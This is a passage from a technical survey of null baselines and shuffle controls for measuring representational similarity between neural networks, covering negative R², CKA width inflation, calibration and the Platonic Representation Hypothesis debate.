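Shuffling only the test pairs doesn't change the map, so its predictions have the same variance as on true pairs. For the best linear map with a true R² of r, that variance is r times the target's, so the expected score on mismatched pairs is −r. A map that scores 0.8 on true pairs therefore scores −0.8 on average on mismatched ones. The gap of 1.6 is twice the original score, so it adds no information.

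Scores based on task performance can also fall below their uninformed value. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) translated activations from one language model and inserted them into another while it was answering questions. With nothing inserted, the receiving model produced the right answer 8.8% of the time. Random vectors of the same length reduced this to zero, and translated activations from the wrong question also lowered it. Translated activations should be compared with the 8.8% baseline, since a researcher can always get that score by inserting nothing. Beating the random vectors would show only that the translated activations did less damage.

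This table gives the expected scores when both networks have 1,000 columns.

| Method | Expected shuffled R² | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Least squares, in-sample | p/(n − 1) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Least squares | −p/(n − p − 1) | −1.00 | −0.11 |
| Ridge, penalty tuned on shuffled pairs | close to 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Whitened Procrustes | −1 for large n | −2.0 | −1.1 |
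| Unwhitened Procrustes | −tr(Σ_X)/tr(Σ_Y) | depends on scale | depends on scale |
| Unwhitened Procrustes with fitted scale | close to 0 for large n | −0.3 | −0.07 |
| Test-only shuffle of the best linear map | −r | −r | −r |

### Negative scores in the statistical literature

Statisticians have long dealt with negative R² outside neural networks. In *The out-of-sample R²*, Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) define the score by comparing a model with a null model that always predicts the training mean, so a negative value means that the null model predicts new data better. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) applies the same baseline and interpretation of negative values to life outcomes in a survey.

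If the formula uses the mean of the data being scored instead, predicting the training mean gives a score below 0. In *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016) show that with n elements, the score is 1 − n²/(n − 1)² under leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each element from all the others. This is −0.23 for 10 elements and −0.002 for 1,000.

Their proof also explains why leave-one-out predictions can have a correlation of exactly −1 with the targets. If the targets average zero over the whole dataset, the mean of the targets that remain after leaving out element i is −yᵢ/(n − 1). A model that predicts this mean therefore gives every element its true value multiplied by the same negative constant. This happens because removing a high value lowers the average of the rest. The same effect can occur in classification. With ten elements in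 each of two classes, leaving one out makes its class the minority, so a rule that guesses the majority class is always wrong and scores 0%, where chance is 50%.

Researchers can compute cross-validated R² by pooling the squared errors from all folds or by averaging the R² of each fold, a distinction that Hawinkel and colleagues draw. In ten-fold cross-validation on 100 normally distributed values, predicting the training mean scores about −0.02 with pooling and about −0.16 with averaging. The average is lower because a fold that happens to have little variance gets a very low score. The choice makes little difference in an alignment study with thousands of test elements, but it matters when a study reports R² separately for each short document or each protein.

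Scores below chance also occur when a researcher applies an already trained probe to new data, and there the spread of the null distribution matters more than its mean. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) transferred a probe from one dataset to another and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. At two layers the AUC was 0.22 and 0.18. Both values fell within the study's null band, although an ordinary test found them significantly below chance and they could be mistaken for a strong signal with the sign reversed. Many of the probe's other scores were also no different from those of arbitrary directions in activation space, which can separate two sets of texts quite well by accident, ranking either set higher.

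### How a shuffled score can be positive

No held-out value in the table is above zero, so a clearly positive shuffled R² comes from something other than the fitting method, such as the scoring formula, an overlap between training and test data, or the shuffle.

The scoring formula is the easiest to check. R² should measure each target column's variation from that column's own mean. Suppose the code uses one mean for the whole matrix, which in many numerical libraries takes only a missing argument. If half the columns have a mean of 0.5 and half have a mean of −0.5, all with unit variance, the overall mean is 0 and the average squared deviation from it is 1.25. Predicting every column's own mean leaves an error of 1, so a map that ignores X scores

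1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2

The mistake raises every score below 1. In this example, it turns a correct R² of 0.70 into 0.76, and whitened Procrustes would score −0.6 on random pairs instead of −1. Language model activations often have a few columns with very large means, so the mistake could raise their scores much more.

Leakage between training and test sets has a similar effect when the same re-paired rows appear in both, because the map scores on those rows as it does in-sample. With 1,000 columns and 2,000 training elements, least squares would score 0.50 on the leaked rows and −1.00 on the rest, so the total becomes positive once more than two thirds of the test rows have leaked. With 10,000 training elements, the total becomes positive once just over half of the test rows have leaked.

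If the data contain duplicates and the researcher shuffles distinct items, then gives every copy of an item the same partner, a map can learn that partner in training and reproduce it in testing. The probes in Hewitt and Liang's control task did this with fixed random tags. Duplicates don't cause this problem under an ordinary shuffle, because each copy gets a different random partner.

A shuffled score can also be positive because the control reports the best of many fits. *Functional Subspace* fitted regressions with two predictors to 1,000 examples. Its shuffled scores were 0.01 or 0.02 for all 36 combinations of model and task, while the true scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. If these are in-sample scores, a single shuffled regression should average 2/999, or about 0.002. But *Functional Subspace* reports the mean of the best three scores over all layers and 30 components. A model with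 32 layers would have 960 regressions, and if they were independent, the best three would average about 0.013. So the published shuffled scores are about what we would expect by chance.

The remaining cause is a shuffle that keeps part of the correspondence. Suppose the elements are sentences on different topics, differences between topics account for 30% of the variance in Y, and X identifies the topic. If the researcher shuffles only within topics, a least-squares map can still learn the average activation for each topic and score about 0.3. This score correctly estimates how well the map does from topic alone, and comparing it with the score from the true pairing shows how much the exact pairing adds.

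*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used this kind of shuffle on probes that detect risky requests. Its test set contains 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request, and the score is the share of pairs that the probe ranks correctly. The control re-paired the harmless requests within each category 10,000 times. The shuffled scores were high, from 0.71 to 0.88 across five language models, because a probe that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in general will also rank most of the new pairs correctly.

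Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest true score, 0.83, with a shuffled average of 0.71 (p = 0.0004). Qwen 2.5 32B had a true score of 0.93, with a shuffled average of 0.88 (p = 0.0504). On this evidence, the Llama probe responds more clearly to the exact pairing than the Qwen probe does, despite its lower true score.

A partial shuffle can preserve much of the measured alignment. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave every image in a collection the caption of a similar image, so that no image kept its own. Two human annotators both judged an estimated 61% of the new captions wrong, but CKA between the image and text representations kept 92% of its margin over random re-pairing. CKA was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for a partial random shuffle that left 80% of the captions in place.

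CKA compares elements two at a time, which explains the second number. If 80% of images keep their captions, only 0.8², or 64%, of image pairs have both captions intact. Random swaps disrupt the remaining pairs badly, while swaps between similar images barely affect them. In the same researchers' tests on 22 image-text models, the share of images for which the model ranked the assigned caption first fell to about a tenth of its original value. A shuffle that preserves groups can therefore leave one score almost unchanged while sharply lowering another.

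### Comparing the true score with the shuffled one

Scores of 0, −0.1 and −1 can all mean that a method found no relation. A score of −1 is no more reassuring than the others, because it shows only that the method makes large predictions whether or not it has any information. Ridge regression scores close to 0 on random pairs because its predictions stay near the mean, which is the best a map can do when the source carries no information about the target.

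The same problem affects the gap between the true and shuffled scores. Suppose every canonical correlation between two networks equals ρ and n is very large. The table compares least squares with whitened Procrustes on the same data.

| ρ | Least squares, true | Shuffled | Gap | Whitened Procrustes, true | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.80 | −1 | 0.20 |
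| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 | −1 | 1.80 |

Whitened Procrustes predicts slightly to much worse in every row, yet its gap is always larger. In the top row, a relation that accounts for 1% of the variance produces a gap of 0.20. Both halves of the table describe the same networks, so a wider gap can't be evidence that one method has found more genuine structure. If a rotation reaches 0.80 on true pairs, that score shows that a restricted kind of map is nearly as good as an unrestricted one, but the −1 on shuffled pairs adds no evidence for this.

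Žliobaitė and Tatti offer a correction that looks as if it might help. They rescale R² by the score of the naive predictor:

(R² − R²_naive) / (1 − R²_naive)

This is equivalent to dividing the model's error by the naive predictor's error, which makes sense because the naive predictor is the best available without X. Replacing R²_naive with a shuffled score divides by the error of a shuffled map instead. For whitened Procrustes, that error is twice the error of the mean, so the correction compares the map with a weaker baseline than the mean. The correction turns the whitened Procrustes scores in the table into ρ and leaves the least-squares scores at ρ². At ρ = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.25, so they are still on different scales.

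Subtracting the shuffled score can mislead even when the score has a well-known chance level. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) tested in a randomised trial whether the format of a psychological theory affects how similarly two language models turn it into a program. One outcome was the AUC for matching the programs, minus the average AUC over 512 shuffles. The average shuffled AUC was within 0.002 of 0.5 in three of the trial's four combinations of hypothesis and analysis method, but it was 0.436 in the fourth.

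Panossian points out that subtracting 0.436 instead of 0.5 adds 0.064 to the subtracted score without any change in the real AUC. This inflation did not create a false finding, because the difference between the two formats was −0.002 (p = 0.58), and any shift common to both formats would cancel in that difference. If a study reported the subtracted score on its own, the inflation would remain in the result.

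It is safer to leave the true score as it is and find its place in the null distribution. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) does this for R², and warns that when the observed R² is small and only just above the rejection threshold, the model may predict poorly even though the test is significant. An alignment study should therefore compare the true score with the null distribution, to test whether the pairing mattered, and with 0, to check whether the map predicts better than the mean. A whitened Procrustes map with a true score of −0.80 might be well above its null distribution and still predict worse than the mean.

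The spread of the null distribution also depends on the method. Chance agreement between predictions and targets changes R² in proportion to the size of the predictions, so R² varies more across shuffles for whitened Procrustes than for ridge. For whitened Procrustes, its standard deviation is roughly 2/√(md), where m is the number of test elements and d is the effective number of directions over which the target's variance is spread. With 1,000 test elements, this is about 0.06 if one direction dominates the target and 0.009 if 50 contribute equally. For a well-tuned ridge map, the standard deviation is close to zero in both cases.

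Each shuffled map also needs its own score. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026), an audit of probes that predict when a model is uncertain, describes an earlier version of its analysis that averaged the predictions of 20 shuffled probes and then scored the average. Averaging cancels noise, which gave the control an unfair advantage, so the revised analysis scores each shuffle separately. Averaging K independent shuffled predictions divides their variance by K, so 20 shuffled whitened Procrustes maps would have an R² of −0.05 when averaged, instead of −1 each. A real map with c = 0.45 has an R² of −0.10, so it would score below the averaged control even though it beats a typical single shuffled map by 0.9.

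Other similarity measures have their own null values. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied eight of them to mismatched samples from image classifiers, and only three fell to zero. The Bures measure stayed furthest from zero, so the paper cautions against reading much into Bures values of 0.48 to 0.60 between networks of different designs. The control gives single values without intervals or p-values, so it can show that a measure's baseline isn't zero, but it can't show whether a small difference from that baseline is meaningful.

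A researcher can check the expected score by running the whole pipeline on random numbers. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) recommends reporting such null examples, with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real data, alongside the error of a model that predicts only the mean. If whitened Procrustes scores −1.1 on random matrices with 10,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the code agrees with the formula. If the shuffled activations score 0.2, the fitting method is not responsible, and the difference may come from the column means, overlap between training and test rows, or groups that the shuffle left intact.

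## How much apparent similarity comes from network width and from searching over layers?

Held-out scoring keeps the average shuffled R² of a fitted map at or below zero. CKA, CCA and nearest-neighbour overlap have no test set, so chance agreement between unrelated networks raises their scores. For CKA and CCA, the increase depends on network width. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and chance raises that score more in deeper networks because they have more pairs to search. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so these two effects alone could make them look more alike.

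### How width raises CKA

Suppose X and Y are independent, and within each network every column has unit variance and no correlation with the others. The covariance between a column of X and a column of Y averages zero over many samples. In any one sample it lies a little above or below zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The cross-covariance matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1) contains p × q of these covariances, so

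E‖C‖² = pq/(n − 1)

as Gröger and colleagues prove. CKA divides ‖C‖² by the sizes of the networks' own covariance matrices. If these are exactly the identity, their sizes are √p and √q, and the chance level of CKA is √(pq)/(n − 1). For two networks of equal width this is p/(n − 1), the same as the expected in-sample R² of least squares on random pairs.

For two networks of width d with normally distributed activations on n elements, the chance level of CKA is d/(n + d), which approaches 1 as d grows. CKA compares the networks' n × n similarity matrices. In a very wide random network, each element is far more similar to itself than to any other element, so the similarity matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, though never exactly one in real samples. The chance level is high because two such matrices agree closely however the elements are paired.

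CKA is also inflated when the networks are related. If it would equal r with unlimited data, then with n elements it is about (rn + d)/(n + d). The table uses 1,024 elements, and its last two columns show results explained below.

| Width of both networks | CKA, unrelated | CKA, true value 0.25 | Largest canonical correlation, unrelated | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
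| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all re-pairings:

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension equal to the square of the summed variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. A layer 4,096 wide whose variance is spread equally over 50 directions has a participation ratio of 50. Two such layers have a chance CKA of 0.05, not the 0.80 that their width would suggest. Width is still a useful guide in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of vision models that differed only in width, using 1,024 images. The 95th percentile of the shuffled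 scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the pair's combined width.

The expected nearest-neighbour overlap under random pairing does not depend on network width. For each element, the researcher lists the k nearest elements in X and the k nearest in Y, then computes the fraction of the first list that also appears in the second. Under random pairing, the second list is a random draw of k elements from the other n − 1, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1).

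### Canonical correlations

The theorem by Kornblith and colleagues from the first section describes the extreme case of the width effect. Once the width reaches n, any score that ignores invertible linear maps is the same for all full-rank representations. The CCA score is then always 1, and n − 1 columns are enough because centring removes one dimension. Kornblith and colleagues add that the scale these scores ignore is meaningful, because gradient descent learns the high-variance directions of its input first and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components.

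Chance correlations are large even when the width is well below n. Suppose each network's activation matrix has n rows and cn columns. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two column spaces, and under random pairing their squares average about c. The largest is much higher because CCA chooses directions to maximize it.

To find its size, choose axes in n-dimensional space so that the columns of X span the first cn of them, and treat Y as normal noise. For a weight vector v of length 1, let a be the length of Yv along those first axes and b its length along the rest. The squared correlation between Yv and its best match in X is λ = a²/(a² + b²), which is equivalent to √(1 − λ)·a − √λ·b = 0. For a typical v, a is about √(cn) and b is about √((1 − c)n). Choosing v after seeing the data can raise the left-hand side by about √(cn), the square root of the number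 of free weights. After division by √n, the largest possible λ satisfies

√(1 − λ)·√c + √c = √λ·√(1 − c)

The solution is λ = 4c(1 − c), so the largest chance correlation is

ρ_max = √(4c(1 − c))

At c = 0.1 (for example, 1,000 columns and 10,000 elements), the largest canonical correlation is 0.6, while the root mean square of the correlations is only 0.32. The largest reaches 1 at c = 0.5, as expected, since two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than n must share a direction.

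Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, report both the leading and mean correlations, which give quite different impressions. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, in 23 language models. In each model they selected the units that best predict this behaviour, reduced them to a few principal directions, and ran CCA between models on matched examples. As a control, they repeated the comparison with randomly chosen units.

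| Units compared | Leading correlation | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, by activation | 0.938 | 0.515 |
| Random, by activation | 0.367 | 0.222 |
| Selected, by contribution to the layer's output | 0.974 | 0.648 |
| Random, by contribution to the layer's output | 0.317 | 0.233 |

The selected units are more alike than the random ones on either summary. But 0.974 suggests nearly identical representations, whereas the mean of 0.648 suggests that some directions match well and others do not. The random units' mean of 0.222 is not a chance level, because those units responded to the same examples in the correct pairing. It may combine chance with a real relation that any two groups of units would have. Shuffling the pairing and rerunning CCA would separate the two.

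### Searching over layers

If chance scores are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the highest of M scores exceeds their mean by at most about σ√(2 ln M), or 3.7σ for the 1,024 layer pairs of two 32-layer models. Gröger and colleagues prove a bound of this form that holds even when the scores depend on one another, as scores from neighbouring layers do.

Searching over layers alone adds little apparent similarity when the number of elements, n, is large. For debiased CKA, a version with a chance level of zero, Shi and colleagues show that the standard deviation over re-pairings is √(2/(n(n − 3))). With 1,024 elements this is 0.0014, so searching 1,024 layer pairs adds about 0.005. The search distorts raw CKA more, because layers differ in effective dimension, and therefore in chance level, and taking the maximum tends to select layers with a high chance level.

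The shuffled control therefore has to repeat the search, using the same permutation for every layer, as described earlier. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their chance scores are correlated. If every layer had its own permutation, the 1,024 scores would vary independently and their maximum would be too high, so the control would hide some real similarity.

Correcting the score for each layer pair and then taking the maximum does not remove the inflation from searching over layers. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers contained only noise, with 2 to 128 layers per model. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, and so did the highest individually corrected score. When they corrected the maximum itself, using the maximum from each shuffle, the result stayed flat as the number of layers grew.

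### Calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues turn the control into a corrected similarity score:

s_cal = (s − τ) / (s_max − τ)

Here s is the observed score, s_max is the highest value the measure can take (usually 1), and τ is a threshold from the shuffled scores. If s is below τ, the calibrated score is 0. To find τ at the 5% level with 200 shuffles, the researcher sorts the observed and shuffled scores together from lowest to highest and takes the 191st of the 201. If the networks are unrelated and the pairings are exchangeable, the calibrated score exceeds 0 at most 5% of the time.

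The division is needed to remove the width effect. In the table of CKA values, subtracting the chance level from the column with a true value of 0.25 leaves 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05, so wider networks would look less alike. Dividing these differences by one minus the chance level gives 0.25 in every row. With 1,024 elements, τ is close enough to the average chance level to use in its place. The result is exact only when both networks have the same participation ratio. Otherwise the calibrated score is somewhat too low.

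In simulations with 128 to 4,096 elements and widths from 128 to 2,048, raw CKA between independent networks rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This held for both normal and heavy-tailed noise. When the simulated networks shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Subtracting the average shuffled score also removed the false similarity between unrelated networks. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores worked less well, because chance CKA scores can have a skewed distribution. The threshold settled after about 50 shuffles, though Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.

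Calibration gives every measure the same zero and the same maximum, but the values between them still mean different things, and a calibrated score is not a share of explained variance. The formula has the same form as Žliobaitė and Tatti's rescaling of R², so it affects fitted maps in the same way. A whitened Procrustes R² of 0.9, with τ close to −1, becomes (0.9 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.95, which is the underlying correlation. A ridge R² of 0.9 stays at 0.9 because its τ is close to 0.

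### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

Huh and colleagues supported the Platonic Representation Hypothesis partly with evidence that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images as the elements, giving each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model. The ratio of width to number of elements ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level of CKA could differ greatly between models.

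For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers, as Huh and colleagues had done. They then correlated this score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

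Neighbour overlap kept its trend, while the global measures lost about half of theirs. The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on which elements are close together but not on the overall geometry. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

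After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, most of them at the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure. The dispute is over whether they share more of it as they improve. A correlation of 0.45 is some evidence that they do, though weaker evidence than 0.86.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the Platonic hypothesis, cites the calibration results as a sign that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations between ever larger representations. That is a fair account of the lost trend, but the paper does not distinguish the trend from the alignment as a whole, and the p-values count against applying the same explanation to both.

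Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on how close the neighbours are. They used a version of CKA with a narrow kernel, which treats two elements as similar only if they are very close. Raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near 0. With such a narrow kernel, each element is similar only to itself in both networks, so the matrices match under any pairing. The result is consistent with the models agreeing on which elements are neighbours but not on the distances between them, although a kernel this narrow may leave too few similar pairs to compare.

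### Replies to the calibration result

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can remove the CKA trend. When a study takes the maximum over layers, τ lies close to the highest chance level of any layer pair. But the highest observed score may come from a different pair with a much lower chance level. Suppose a small and a large language model each have two layers, and a researcher compares each model with one layer of a vision model.

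| Language model | Layer | Raw CKA | Chance level | Calibrated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Small | B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Large | A | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Large | B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Layer A gives the maximum in both models, and at that layer the larger model is more similar to the vision model, with or without calibration. But calibrating the maximum subtracts layer B's chance level rather than layer A's. The small model then scores (0.30 − 0.12)/0.88 = 0.20 and the large one (0.35 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.13, so the trend reverses. The procedure is still a valid test of whether any layers are related, but it's a poor measure of how similarity grows because the correction depends on layers that didn't produce the score.

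They tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA had the same sign as before in each of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

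LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so no trend within either family can have a p-value below 1/6. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum should have restored the LLaMA-1 trend, as it does in the toy example. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would keep its sign, but it fell to −0.88, so the choice of what to calibrate can't fully explain the results for that family.

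Preprocessing can matter as much as calibration. When Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling every vector to unit length, as Huh and colleagues had, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This reversal is a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis as well as the Platonic one, because neighbour overlap is the measure whose results had held after calibration.

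Debiased CKA also removes the width effect. Raw CKA includes the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, which compare each element with itself. These entries are large in both networks under any pairing, which inflates the score. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the remaining sums. Its average over re-pairings is then exactly 0 for every pair of layers, whatever their effective dimension, so all the layers in a search have the same baseline. It needs shuffles only to compute a p-value or to correct for the search itself. The method applies only to CKA, whereas calibration works for any measure with a known maximum.

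The published results for debiased CKA conflict. In the four families above, calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less. Gröger and colleagues, who call it unbiased CKA, found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. Their result is hard to explain, because with 1,024 elements the threshold should be close to zero for every pair of models, and subtracting nearly the same small number from every score can hardly change a correlation. The 0.65 may be more informative than the −0.01, since debiased CKA has no width effect even before calibration. That correlation is evidence for some global convergence, at least with the usual preprocessing.

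Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of elements. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) measured it on up to a million image–caption pairs. With one neighbour per element, the overlap between vision and language models fell by a factor of 50 as the collection grew, while the overlap between models of the same modality fell by at most a factor of 2. Shi and colleagues found a similar decline with 10 neighbours. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384.

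The chance level k/(n − 1) also fell, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap was about 2 times chance in the small collection and 14 times chance in the large one. A researcher could use the raw score to report that alignment collapsed, or the ratio to chance to report that it became much clearer. Calibration does not resolve this disagreement, because the calibrated score falls from roughly 0.05 to 0.01 even though the ratio rises.

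Ten neighbours are the closest 4% of images in a collection of 256 but the closest 0.06% in a collection of 16,384, so the two overlap scores measure similarity at different scales. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours k in proportion to the number of images n, the overlap stayed nearly stable. The "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis was measured with 10 neighbours among 1,024 elements, so it concerns roughly the closest 1% and may be much weaker at finer scales.

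You et al. defend global convergence with another measure, the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the elements. They report that the trees of vision and language models overlap more as the models grow. But Shi et al. found that about 88% of the shared links join an element to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap mostly repeats the local result. The other shared links exceeded their chance level in nearly all model pairs, but showed no clear trend with model size.

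### Matching features before comparing them

Searching can also affect how rows are paired. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the activations. In this study, the rows of X and Y are decoder vectors instead of activations for sentences, so they have no natural pairing and the researchers had to construct one.

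For each feature in one model, they chose the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over the same tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among the five tokens that activated each feature most strongly. In the main analysis they also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. They then scored the paired decoder vectors with SVCCA and by comparing the distances between features. The middle layers of several model pairs, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, had high scores.

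The null distribution came from random pairings of features, whereas each real partner was selected as the best match among tens of thousands of candidates. This difference is a limited problem because the matching used activations and the scoring used decoder vectors. If activations carried no information about how the decoder vectors are arranged, the best-correlated partners would score no higher than random ones. A higher score than the random pairings therefore shows that activations do carry some of this information.

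The filters are a bigger concern. Lan and colleagues report that discarding the punctuation-like pairs raised the scores significantly and that removing shared partners raised them slightly. If the random pairings use only features that passed these filters, the null distribution doesn't include the effect of choosing them. A stricter control would shuffle how tokens are matched between the two models, recompute the activation correlations, choose the best partners again and apply the same filters. Features with similar activation rates would still tend to be paired, because they are more likely to correlate highly by chance. The control would therefore show how much of the score comes from activation rates, a marginal statistic that random pairing doesn't account for.

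Random pairings correct for the number of features, which matters for SVCCA. If 500 pairs remain and SVCCA keeps 100 directions from each model, then c = 100/500 = 0.2 and the largest chance correlation is 0.8. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features on one subject, such as emotions. They shuffled the pairs within each group to test whether the individual pairing matters beyond the shared subject, and separately compared the groups with random sets of features of the same size.

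None of these shuffles can show that training produced the similarity. Both models read the same tokens, so features that respond to particular words could match even if one model were untrained. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues compare autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m with autoencoders trained on a copy of the model with randomised weights. The randomised copy's features must also be matched to partners, so this baseline can include the matching step that the random pairings leave out. The similarity due to training would be the amount by which the similarity between two trained models exceeds this baseline, after the same matching and filtering.

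## When does an unrestricted shuffle give the wrong baseline?

An unrestricted shuffle can pair any row of X with any row of Y. If the elements depend on one another, as tokens from the same document do, the shuffled scores vary too little and unrelated networks can look related. The shuffle also removes both coarse information, such as an element's category, and the element's individual identity, so the gap between true and shuffled scores reflects the loss of both. It leaves each network's marginal statistics intact, so any similarity between those statistics stays in the baseline, even though that similarity may itself be a finding.

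### Elements that depend on one another

Suppose the elements are 100,000 tokens, 1,000 from each of 100 documents. Within each network, the activations of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.3, because subject and style affect the whole document. Tokens from different documents are uncorrelated, and the two networks are unrelated.

Take one column x from the first network and one column y from the second, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance in the sample is the average of xᵢyᵢ. It should be close to zero, with a variance of

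(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Each token contributes 1 to the double sum when paired with itself and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for each of the other 999 tokens in its document. The variance is therefore

(1 + 999 × 0.09)/n ≈ 91/n

An unrestricted shuffle mixes tokens across documents, so the shuffled covariances have a variance of only about 1/n. The true null distribution is about 9.5 (√91) times as wide as the shuffled one. A researcher who tested the covariance at the 5% level against the shuffled distribution would judge two unrelated columns to be related about 84% of the time.

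The 100,000 tokens carry as much information about the covariance as 1,100 independent ones. Ten times as many tokens per document would raise that number only to 1,110, while ten times as many documents would raise it to 11,000. The inflation depends on the product of the two correlations, so it disappears if the tokens are independent in either network.

Held-out scoring doesn't solve the problem if the researcher splits the tokens at random, because every document then has tokens in both the training and test sets. Suppose each network has 1,000 columns and the correlation arises because each document shifts all its tokens by a random offset, drawn independently for each network. The 100 offsets in X point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear map can send each one to the same document's offset in Y. On test tokens from those documents, least squares would reach an R² of roughly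 0.2, while a free shuffle would score about −0.01. Splitting by document prevents this false fit because the test documents' offsets don't appear in the training data.

The shuffle also has to preserve the dependence between rows from the same document. In whole-group permutation, the researcher moves all of one document's rows in Y, in their original order, to the position of another document. Tokens keep their neighbours, so the shuffled covariances vary as widely as chance covariances do. The documents must have equal lengths, which usually means truncating some of them. The number of documents limits how small the p-value can be. Five documents have 120 possible arrangements, so p cannot fall below 1/120. With four documents the minimum is 1/24, just under 0.05.

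For a single long text, the researcher can cut Y into blocks of consecutive tokens and shuffle the blocks. The blocks must be much longer than the distance over which tokens remain correlated, or the null distribution will still be too narrow. A novel of 100,000 tokens cut into blocks of 1,000 leaves 100 blocks to shuffle.

A circular shift moves every row of Y down by the same number of places and wraps the rows that fall off the end around to the beginning. It preserves the relation between neighbouring rows everywhere except at the join. There are at most n − 1 shifts, and shifts of nearly the same length give nearly the same score, so the number of independent comparisons is smaller still. Circular shifts also work only if the text behaves similarly from start to finish. If both networks' activations drift over a story, a shift breaks up the shared drift and the baseline is too low.

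Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used several of these controls. The study used ridge regression on the features of eight language models to predict brain activity recorded while people followed films, stories and a podcast. Cross-validation kept blocks of time together. The controls included circular shifts, block shuffles within a story, shuffled token order and random features with the same autocorrelation (similarity between neighbouring moments) as the real ones.

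In 67 of 432 configurations, the real features beat both a low-level baseline and the strongest available control. But averaged over participants, they scored 0.04 to 0.07 below the strongest control in all three datasets. The strongest control was most often either random features with matched autocorrelation or a circular shift, as we would expect if dependence between time points widens the spread of chance scores.

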